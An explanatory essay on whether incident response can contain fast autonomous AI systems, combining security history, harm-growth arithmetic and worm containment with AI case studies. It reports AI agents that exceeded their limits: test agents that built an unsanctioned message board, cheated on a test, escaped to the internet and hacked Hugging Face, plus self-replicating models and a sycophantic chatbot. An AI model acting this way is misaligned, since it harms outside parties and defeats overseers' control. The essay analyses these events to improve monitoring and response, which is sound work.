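# Can incident response keep fast autonomous systems safe?

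## The incident-response model and what it assumes

Incident response is the practice of detecting a harmful event, containing it, removing its cause, repairing the damage and learning from it. Computer-security teams developed the method for break-ins and malicious software, and AI companies now apply it to their models. A company releases a model, watches how it behaves, restricts or withdraws it if something goes wrong, and changes the next version accordingly. People who work this way accept that testing may not catch every fault before release, and they assume they will have time to react. That assumption is doubtful for a fast autonomous system, which chooses and carries out actions without approval for each one, faster than a person can follow.

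### The cycle in computer security

The usual starting point is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Its 2012 guide presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review whose findings informed preparation. In the guide's third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) kept the steps but dropped the cycle because incidents had changed. They explain that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two and gather the lessons afterwards. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so they recommend that organizations share lessons as soon as they find them.

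In an ordinary incident, an employee opens an attachment to a phishing email (one that impersonates a trusted sender), and the attachment installs a program that starts encrypting the company's shared files. The company has prepared by keeping backups and logs and by writing a plan that names who may disconnect a machine. Monitoring software raises an alert because hundreds of files are changing every minute. A responder rules out a scheduled job as the cause and disconnects the employee's laptop from the network. This step, called containment, stops the harm from growing but doesn't remove its cause. Next the team deletes the program, disables the stolen account and patches the flaw that let the program run. It checks that last night's backup is clean and restores the files from it. Then it writes up the incident and tightens the mail filter.

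Some of these steps can happen without a person. For example, Nelson and colleagues suggest configuring antivirus software to quarantine malware automatically, or authorizing an internet provider to act automatically against a flood of hostile traffic. They also want human handlers to be able to choose containment actions themselves.

### How the cycle reached AI

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, applied incident response to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They assumed that testing before release will miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to extend a released model, such as connecting it to outside tools. They proposed five kinds of correction: block particular users, limit how often anyone can call the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They made these corrections part of the usual cycle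 of preparing, monitoring, acting and following up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the same corrections as one layer in a wider set of defences.

OpenAI made a correction of this kind in 2025. On April 25, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* records that the company restored the earlier version the following week. In a later post-mortem, OpenAI explained that its behavioural tests before release had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company then began adding such tests. The incident-response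 cycle worked in this case, where OpenAI had an earlier version to restore and people could see the fault by reading the replies, but it could not undo what the model had already told users.

The larger companies now have standing plans for incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which teams assess the severity of a suspected incident, contain it, look for the root cause and decide whether the law requires a report. Teams may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Regulators and the press can be slow. In one fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, it takes investigative journalists to discover that agents built on a company's model are running a campaign to destabilize a small country. Public databases collect real incidents so that the whole industry can learn from them.

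The problem with GPT-4o was what it wrote, but an AI agent also takes actions. In an agent, a language model plans a step, uses a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and plans the next step. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. They may also add a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that checks the agent's actions or reasoning for signs of trouble.

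A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an on-the-loop arrangement for training and testing the company's strongest models. Detectors scan the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if both targets are met, an agent could keep working for most of an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI set this up after an unreleased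 model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Other designers put the whole cycle inside the agent. *AIR* (2026) presents a system that checks after each step whether the agent's action has caused an incident. If it has, the agent follows a prepared remedy and then writes a rule to catch similar plans in future. The response doesn't have to wait for a person, but because the check comes after the step, the first harmful action of its kind still goes through.

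### Prevention, blocking and resilience

Incident response is easy to confuse with prevention, blocking and resilience, which protect the same systems. Developers prevent incidents by training a model to behave better, testing it, or deciding not to release it. O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote a framework for incident response, still call prevention "the best cure". Blocking stops a particular action after the system proposes it but before it takes effect. Resilience limits the damage when prevention and blocking fail.

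In the phishing case, a filter that removes the email is prevention, an operating system that refuses to run the unknown attachment is blocking, and keeping the payroll on a separate network, so that staff get paid while the shared files are down, is resilience. The categories overlap in places, since backups make a company resilient and are also used for recovery. Automatic quarantine needs some reaction time, however little, because it responds to harm already under way. A block needs none because the harm hasn't started, so a case where a block held is poor evidence that incident response can keep up.

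*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the division between response and resilience central to handling the gravest AI incidents. These are loss-of-control incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Extremely costly cases call for a response plan, but a plan can't help where regaining control is impossible. Infrastructure has to be hardened beforehand so that control could be regained in those cases too, even if at high cost. Gruetzemacher also wants food, medicine and power supplies that can survive the response itself, since officials will hesitate to shut down a network if doing so would cause another catastrophe.

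Corporate security people are moving in a similar direction for more mundane reasons. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a 2026 talk by Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. Porter argued that reactive response no longer scales because an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates it. He advised shifting from response to resilience. This is an analyst's judgement about company practice, and the article gives no measurements to support it.

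### Five conditions

NIST wrote its guidance for organizations that have some chance of keeping up with an incident. The response cycle can succeed only if five things are true of the incident and the people handling it.

1. Someone or something notices the incident early enough. The detection delay is the time from the start of a harmful event until someone or something recognises it as one. Waiting for certainty is expensive: Nelson and colleagues note that the signs of an attack may be more obvious in its later stages, when its impact may also be much larger.
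2. Someone can decide in the time left. This takes authority as well as attention. In another fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, a model is secretly drawing on computing power meant for other customers. The security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep, and the team lead can order a full shutdown only because a written playbook allows it.
3. The means of stopping it works. A developer can restrict a model that customers reach through its servers. It can't restrict copies that it has published or that a thief has taken. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, add that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.
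4. The damage can be repaired, or the victims can bear it. The harm threshold is the amount of damage beyond which a response no longer counts as successful. A clean backup puts the threshold for lost files quite high. For deaths there is no backup.
5. The lesson arrives before a worse incident. A warning shot is a survivable incident that reveals a danger before a worse one occurs, and it helps only if people change something in the interval.

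The total delay in responding to an incident runs from the start of the harmful event until the harm stops growing. It is the sum of the delays in detecting the event, deciding what to do, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect. Detecting the event instantly helps little if people must then hold a meeting before they can decide. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, which suggests that part of the delay could be organizational. Companies could shorten that part without new technology.

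The time available to respond to an incident depends on how much harm people can bear. For example, nobody needs to catch a mislabelled photograph within seconds. Incident response may still work for a system that acts thousands of times faster than its supervisor, if each action does little harm and the harms don't build on one another.

### Wiener's statement of the speed problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, he argued that people cannot assume they will always be able to intervene in a machine they have made.

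The argument holds even if machines are no cleverer than people. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But machines already acted far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, and people could come to understand a machine long after it had finished its task. Criticism that late is useless, even if it is correct. Wiener compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react. To prevent disaster, people's understanding of the machine would have to develop in step with its performance.

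Wiener then distinguished two things a supervisor needs, an action strong enough to change the machine's course and information on which to base that action. Without the information, a working off switch doesn't help. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient can't stand because they can't sense their body's position. When a machine handles incoming data faster than people can, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

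One of Wiener's examples unfolds slowly. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximizes output, and its owner goes bankrupt from a glut of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The harm occurred because the owner learned more slowly than the stock grew, and this relative speed matters more than the speed of the machine itself.

Wiener's remedy was prevention. He argued that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. That standard is hard to meet, and incident response is attractive largely because it seems to make meeting it unnecessary.

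The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had beaten him and was one of Wiener's main examples, replied in *Science* that September. He insisted that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to show come from its programmer (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Even if Samuel was right, the point about speed still holds, because the bottle factory has no will either and follows its instructions exactly.

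### Two mismatches

Wiener's driver is too slow within a single episode. People can also be too slow across episodes, if machines' capabilities change faster than companies, regulators and researchers learn from past events. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* distinguishes these problems. In one version, AI systems act much faster than the human activity they replace. In others, developers produce new AI systems much faster than earlier technologies of similar impact appeared, or society changes faster than it used to.

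Either mismatch can occur without the other. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, a case that O'Brien and colleagues cite as a warning about automated systems. The software acted too fast for the firm, but trading technology changed slowly enough that people had years to study the failure. A sycophantic chatbot presents the opposite problem. Anyone can read its replies as they appear, but a developer may learn little about next year's much more capable model from a test written for this year's fault.

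When a system acts fast, people have less time to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop it, and the obvious remedy is to automate some of those steps. Fast development also reduces the time to learn from incidents. In a 2021 passage quoted by AI Impacts, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried that highly capable AI agents might arrive soon after the first significant warning shots, leaving research and policy little time to absorb the evidence. A faster off switch would not give them more time, but slower development might. OpenAI's August 2026 changes included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and a hold on its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards. OpenAI has also said that it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

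AI Impacts lists several objections. It is unclear that AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies have, or that deliberate steering plays a large part in whether civilizations survive. These objections mainly weaken the claim that speed threatens humanity as a whole, and offer little reassurance to a company with a runaway agent on its network. Another objection, that AI will probably also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, applies at every scale. OpenAI expects this too, and predicts that models will soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. How much this helps depends on which steps the models take over. In OpenAI's own monitoring, software scans and does the first investigation, but the staff it pages still have half an hour to decide.

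## How much delay a growing harm allows

Whether half an hour is too long to spend deciding depends on what the system does in the meantime. A response succeeds if the total delay is shorter than the time the harm takes to reach the harm threshold. Anyone who knows how the harm grows can calculate that time, called the allowed delay, with simple arithmetic.

AI Impacts compares the total delay, T, to a car's stopping distance, which is the distance the car travels while the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before braking, however good the brakes are. Similarly, if staff need 40 minutes to notice a problem and agree what to do, replacing a one-minute shutdown with an instant one only cuts the total delay from 41 minutes to 40.

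### Harm at a steady rate

In the simplest case, harm accumulates at a steady rate r. The harm after a delay T is r × T, so for a harm threshold H, the allowed delay is H / r.

Suppose a faulty agent deletes 50 customer records a second, and the company can tolerate losing 100,000. The allowed delay is 100,000 / 50 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. OpenAI's targets allow half an hour to raise an alert and another half hour to judge it. A team that used the full hour would lose 180,000 records, more than the company can tolerate. If the alert came after two minutes, the team could take the full half hour to judge it and still finish with about a minute to spare.

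When harm accumulates at a constant rate, doubling the tolerable loss doubles the allowed delay, and so does halving the agent's speed. Each minute cut from any part of the response protects 3,000 records.

### Harm that doubles

A harm that spreads behaves differently, because each new case produces more cases. If it starts at size N₀ and doubles every d seconds, its size after a delay T is N₀ × 2^(T/d). Setting this equal to the threshold H and solving for T gives:

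allowed delay = d × log₂(H / N₀)

The logarithm is just the number of doublings needed to get from N₀ to H.

The best-known fast example is Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help) that spread across the internet in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. At that pace, growth from one infected machine to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, or 85 seconds, and growth to 1,000,000 takes about twenty, or 170 seconds. Responders who can tolerate a thousand times as many infections therefore have only about 85 more seconds to act.

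This happens because each doubling adds as much damage as everything before it. An organisation that doubles its tolerance, perhaps by buying spare machines, gains only one doubling time, here 8.5 seconds. The starting size matters in the same way. If an attacker begins with 100 infected machines, the count reaches 1,000 in only 28 seconds.

The doubling time multiplies the logarithm, so slowing the growth helps much more. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues discussed a proposal to limit how often each machine may contact new addresses. They wrote that if every machine adopted the limit, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, though still exponentially. A tenfold slowdown would stretch Slammer's 85 seconds to about 14 minutes, enough time to at least make a phone call.

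### What happened with Slammer

Slammer began infecting machines shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched the previous summer. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic to monitored blocks of internet addresses. Many of these addresses were unused, so almost any traffic to them was suspicious.

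Slammer spread fast because its 376 bytes of code fitted into a single packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each address and spent most of its time waiting for answers. Early on, copies of Slammer averaged about 4,000 probes a second each, and the fastest that researchers observed sent 26,000.

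Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Unchecked doubling from one machine would have reached 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds, but growth slowed, partly because copies of the worm kept probing machines that were already infected or immune, and partly because they were competing for bandwidth. Any real harm levels off like this when it runs out of targets. The doubling formula is therefore a good guide only to the beginning of an outbreak, when a response could still help.

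Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were filtering the worm's traffic within an hour. They were also lucky that Slammer used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that carried little else of importance, so they could block it with little disruption. Moore and colleagues found that the filters relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because even the earliest came long after almost every vulnerable machine was infected. The worm carried no destructive instructions, yet its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, flights and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre.

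Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, some 260 times more slowly than Slammer, and infected more than 359,000 machines. It probably reached more machines than Slammer because more were vulnerable to it. By the formula, people had about six hours before Code Red went from one machine to 1,000, but they didn't stop it either.

### Why the average delay misleads

If a team puts its average response time into the formulas, it will get the right average damage for steady harm, but not the right chance of failure. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and very long ones are rare but possible. If the mean delay equals the allowed 33 minutes, 37% of incidents will take longer than that.

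When harm keeps doubling, the average damage can't be calculated from the average delay. Suppose two incidents each start with one infected machine, and the team stops one immediately and the other after twenty doublings. The average delay is ten doublings, which would produce about 1,000 infected machines, but the two incidents actually average over 500,000.

The general result takes a little calculus. Let m be the mean delay. Under an exponential distribution, the chance that a response is still unfinished at time t shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/m), while unchecked harm grows in proportion to e^(t × ln 2 / d). The expected damage adds up the harm at each possible stopping time, weighted by its probability. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the sum has no finite value. It is finite only when

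m < d / ln 2, or about 1.44 × d

and then the expected damage is N₀ / (1 − m × ln 2 / d). For Slammer the limit is about 12 seconds. Near it, small changes matter a great deal: a mean delay of one doubling time gives an expected damage of 3.3 times the starting size, and a mean of 1.4 doubling times gives 34 times.

The damage from any real harm is finite. Suppose a harm starts with one machine, can't spread beyond 75,000, and meets a response after a mean delay of 1.5 doubling times. A response at exactly the mean delay would leave 2.8 machines infected, and the median incident ends with about two. But the expected number is about 15, because a few very late responses account for most of it, and a team's record could look excellent for years before one of those happens.

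The exponential distribution of delays is an assumption. If a team can guarantee a maximum delay, the expected damage is always finite. If very long delays are more common than the exponential distribution implies, as with a lognormal distribution, and the harm keeps doubling unchecked, the expected damage is infinite whatever the mean delay. For a spreading harm, shortening the slowest responses is therefore probably better than shortening the typical ones.

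The harm varies, as the response does. Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red and found that after four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average. In 95 of the 100 outbreaks, it had infected up to 80%. The outbreaks differed because of luck in the worm's first few probes. Moore and colleagues judged that a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly, so in the rest of their work they used the infection level that covers 95% of outbreaks.

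### When spread dies out

If one action can stop every copy at once, the outbreak ends at whatever size it has reached. But responders often have to find and stop copies one by one while the others keep spreading. The outcome then depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of new copies each copy produces before it is stopped.

On average, one original copy leads to R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R), which is two copies when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, each generation is on average larger than the last, and the outbreak may keep growing, although it can still die out early by chance.

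If a copy produces new copies at a rate b and runs for an average time L, it produces R = b × L new copies on average. To keep R below 1, responders must keep L below 1 / b, which means stopping each copy, on average, before it has produced one more. For a harm that doubles every d seconds when unchecked, 1 / b equals d / ln 2, the same limit as for the mean delay above.

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) expresses the condition as a limit on total probes instead of time. Suppose a worm probes random addresses, a fraction p of which belong to vulnerable machines. If each infected machine can make at most M probes in total, it infects M × p others on average, and the worm is certain to die out if and only if M × p is no more than 1. For Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among some 4.3 billion addresses, the limit is 11,930 probes per machine.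 For Slammer, assuming 120,000 vulnerable machines, it is 35,791.

At 4,000 probes a second, a copy of Slammer would use up its allowance in nine seconds. A stealthy worm that sent one probe a minute would take 25 days. A network that cut off each machine at the limit would contain both worms without anyone having to detect the infection. Sellke and colleagues calculated that a limit of 10,000 probes would, with 99% probability, have kept Code Red below 360 infected machines, or 0.1% of the vulnerable ones. They argued that ordinary machines rarely contact that many different addresses even over weeks, so the limit would seldom disturb legitimate users. But the calculation holds only if the worm picks addresses at random. A worm that carried a list of vulnerable machines would waste almost no probes, so a limit in the thousands would not stop it.

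*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which can pass on a harmful plan or instruction in a message or shared file. It calculates R as the number of other agents that a misbehaving agent passes its plan to before recovering or being contained, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the plan. If half of recipients adopt it, R reaches the threshold of 1 when a misbehaving agent passes the plan to two others before being contained.

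Wu and colleagues also tested how readily agents adopt such plans. In 20 scenarios, the four main systems took a harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work. A group of agents that almost never misbehave alone could therefore be well above the threshold once one of them does. However, the experiment covered only a single step, using harmful work that the researchers had prepared, and they warn that it does not directly give R for a real group of agents.

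Clean-up that is too slow to end an outbreak may still keep it from reaching every agent. *AgentWorm* (2026) models agents that can be reinfected after operators clean them. It assumes that operators clear 5% of infections in each cycle of interaction and estimates a reproduction number (R) of 21 to 32, at which the infection would settle at about 95–97% of agents. The result is a projection from measured attack success rates, but it illustrates how a team could keep repairing agents indefinitely without getting closer to containment.

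R is an average, so it can hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examined outbreaks among AI agents and found that 43% of agents infected early enough to spread the infection passed it to nobody, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. Many outbreaks of that kind would die out by chance, so a string of small incidents is weak evidence that R is below 1. If defenders know which agents the others read most, screening the output of those few could prevent much of the spread.

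### How fast and how wide containment must be

*Internet Quarantine* tested how quickly defenders would have to act against a worm like Code Red, and across how much of the internet. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines, each sending ten probes a second once infected. Containment counted as successful if, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

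Moore and colleagues compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks traffic from the addresses of known infected machines, so defenders must discover every infected machine separately. It worked only if they blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. Content filtering blocks any packet containing the worm's recognisable code, so defenders can block every copy once they have identified that code. It worked if they reacted within two hours.

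Both numbers follow from the formulas. At ten probes a second, a machine reaches the Code Red limit of 11,930 probes in 20 minutes, and R then passes 1. Content filtering stops all copies at once, so the doubling formula applies instead. The simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes, faster than the real one, and would take about two hours and 40 minutes on average to spread from one machine to 3,600, or 1% of the total. The limit falls towards two hours if the response must also contain outbreaks that by chance spread faster than average.

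Faster worms left defenders much less time. To keep a worm that sent 100 probes a second from infecting more than 10% of vulnerable machines, defenders had to start blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes. Copies of the Slammer worm averaged 4,000 probes a second.

All these figures assume that every network takes part. In a more realistic simulation with a two-hour reaction time, the original worm still infected over 25% of vulnerable machines when three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders. Filtering at the 40 largest internet providers, which carry other networks' traffic, could hold the infection below 5%.

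The 100 largest providers together covered 98.9% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but they couldn't keep the infection below 18% against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, however fast they reacted. With no defences, one copy of this worm would find about 680 vulnerable machines in a day. It would still find about seven through the uncovered 1.1% of routes, where reacting sooner doesn't help, so R would stay well above 1.

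### Many copies at human speed

The record-deleting agent worked at 50 records a second. A group of 500 agents would match that rate if each deleted one record every ten seconds, about as fast as a person clicking through a list. The total harm and the allowed delay of 33 minutes would be the same, but the response would be harder because stopping one agent would extend the allowed delay by only four seconds.

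Suppose a team notices the problem immediately and starts shutting down the agents at a rate of one a minute. By the time it reaches the last agent, more than eight hours later, the group will have deleted about 750,000 records. Even at one shutdown every ten seconds, the loss would be about 125,000 records, still above the threshold. The team needs a way to stop all the agents at once, such as revoking a password they share.

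A real case involved more agents than that. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Greenblatt, a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had found a cheat that worked across the whole test.

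Wu and colleagues report more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Shutting down one agent would have removed one of 700 attackers and left its messages for the others to read. Cutting off access to the board might have achieved more, at least until the agents found another channel.

Groups of this size are also getting cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, as of November 2026. If that capacity goes into more agents instead of faster ones, the total rate of harm can rise even if no single agent becomes harder to follow.

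### A fast system with a limit and a slow one without

Whether a system is too fast for incident response depends on how the harm grows, how large it is at the start and how much damage people can bear. If that is right, responders should be able to manage a very fast system when something limits its damage, while a slow system whose harm spreads could do more damage than people can bear before its supervisors stop it. The table compares some cases using illustrative thresholds.

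| Case | Growth | Harm threshold | Allowed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deleting 50 records a second | Steady | 100,000 records | 33 minutes |
| Agent deleting 5,000 records a second, with access to only 80,000 | Steady, then stops | 100,000 records | Unlimited |
| Slammer | Doubles every 8.5 seconds | 1,000 machines | 85 seconds |
| Code Red | Doubles every 37 minutes | 1,000 machines | 6 hours |
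| AI model that copies itself | Doubles every 54 minutes | 1,000 copies | 9 hours |

The agent that deletes 5,000 records a second takes 16 seconds to delete all 80,000 records it can access. That is too fast for anyone to intervene, but the loss can't reach the threshold, so staff can wait until the next morning to read the logs and start re-entering data. This works only if the access limit holds and the threshold is right. If some of those records were irreplaceable, the company might not be able to bear losing even 80,000.

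The self-copying model comes from an experiment by the research group Palisade. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI models copy themselves onto other servers, where the new copies could do the same. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and a chain of three took two hours and 41 minutes (about 54 minutes each), which is slow enough for a person to follow every step comfortably.

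If every copy produced another at that pace, a team that left at six in the evening with one copy running would return at nine the next morning to about 100,000. The real number would be far smaller, because the researchers used deliberately vulnerable servers and told the model where to find them, and few servers on the internet have the hardware to run such a model. But intrusions often go unnoticed for much longer than a night, and Air and colleagues point out that responders would have to disable every copy. If they missed one and it still had enough targets, it could grow back to 1,000 copies in nine hours.

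## How quickly incidents are noticed and acted on

Whether responders can act within the allowed delay depends on how long they take in practice. They can lose time at three points: detection (recognising that a harmful event is under way), escalation (getting the alert to someone who can act on it) and attribution (working out whose system is responsible).

Suppose an agent starts copying a hospital's files at noon on a Friday. If no software flags the copying until Monday, detection has failed. If software flags it at 12:05 but nobody reads the alert until Monday, detection was fast but the hospital still loses the files. Even if a technician reads the alert at 12:06 and blocks the agent's address, the agent can return from another address for as long as it runs. Only its owner can switch it off, and the owner may not know the agent is theirs.

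### What the security industry measures

The best-known figures on detection come from Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before discovery in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names. Some spies stayed for almost 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they could no longer find out how those spies had got in. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, and in the rest it came from outside.

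Mandiant also measures how quickly one criminal group hands access to a network to another. The first group breaks in, often by a minor trick such as a malicious advertisement, and the second does the serious damage. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original infection and the second group can start work as soon as it connects. Defenders used to have time to deal with a minor alert during an ordinary shift before the hand-off, but 22 seconds is too short for that. Kutscher advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

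The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to their first move to another machine. Among the criminal intrusions it tracked in 2025, the average was 29 minutes. CrowdStrike describes this as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data began leaving the network within four minutes.

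Both firms sell security services and benefit from alarming numbers. They also disagree about the cause. CrowdStrike says AI has sped up attacks, while Kutscher doesn't see 2025 as a year when AI directly caused breaches, and blames most of them on ordinary human and organizational failures.

The 14-day and 29-minute figures are not directly comparable, so their ratio does not show that defenders are 700 times too slow. The first is a median that includes spies who stay hidden for long periods, the second is an average for criminals who move quickly, and the two firms studied different victims. Mandiant's median also leaves out intrusions that nobody has found yet, so the true figure is probably longer. Neither figure separates detection from escalation. A company whose software raised an alert on the first day, but whose staff read it on the fourteenth, could look the same as a company that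 had no alert at all.

### Warnings from May to early July

These delays are easier to tell apart in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published detailed timelines. The attacking agents came from tests that OpenAI was running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. The tests used ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

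The first clear signals came two months earlier. On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplies software packages. Other agents began leaving notes too, and these grew into a message board, a predecessor of the one that about 1,200 agents used in July. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the open internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner*, Metz and Stone therefore date the company's knowledge to late May, more than six weeks before the breach.

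On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The alert reached people at OpenAI who could act, and within about a day of the event they had correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They recognised that the run's agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

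The agents kept their access for another eight days. OpenAI looked again only because the agents had overloaded the service, which failed late on July 4. On July 5, responders found signs of a takeover and opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times are UTC). They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

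That quick repair dealt only with the service, not the agents. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI's incident response leaders still didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another. The company resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, an average of fewer than three a minute. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That day's average was about five a minute, which is slow enough that a person could read the actions as they happened.

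Most of the agents' actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports, and Hugging Face's staff had to pick out the few that mattered from a large volume of other activity. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the attack, writes for the training organisation SANS that the agents' early probing produced signals that were each too weak for anyone to escalate. Hugging Face also could not have seen every action. The security company Anzenna points out that 4,914 of them took place on other companies' systems over the first two days, before the agents had touched Hugging Face.

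According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents obtained internal information from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11 and ran their first command on one of its machines at 16:07. Late that evening, they used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as a unit. This happened at 22:43 according to Noze's summary and nearer midnight according to OpenAI. OpenAI says the agents went from a single foothold to control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

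A responder would have had more than six hours between the first command and the stolen credential to cut the agents off. Anzenna notes that once the agents used the credential, they had control of two clusters within one second. Whether a human could have responded fast enough therefore depends almost entirely on when the response started.

The response could have started earlier. Anzenna reports that Hugging Face's AI security software had combined signals from several sources into what the company calls "a coherent attack signal", but the software didn't raise the alert's priority, so it never called the on-call staff. Hugging Face hasn't said when the signal first appeared, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was. July 11 was a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

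The last recorded action came on Monday, July 13, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal information. The security team had already cut off network access by then. Hugging Face did well compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days.

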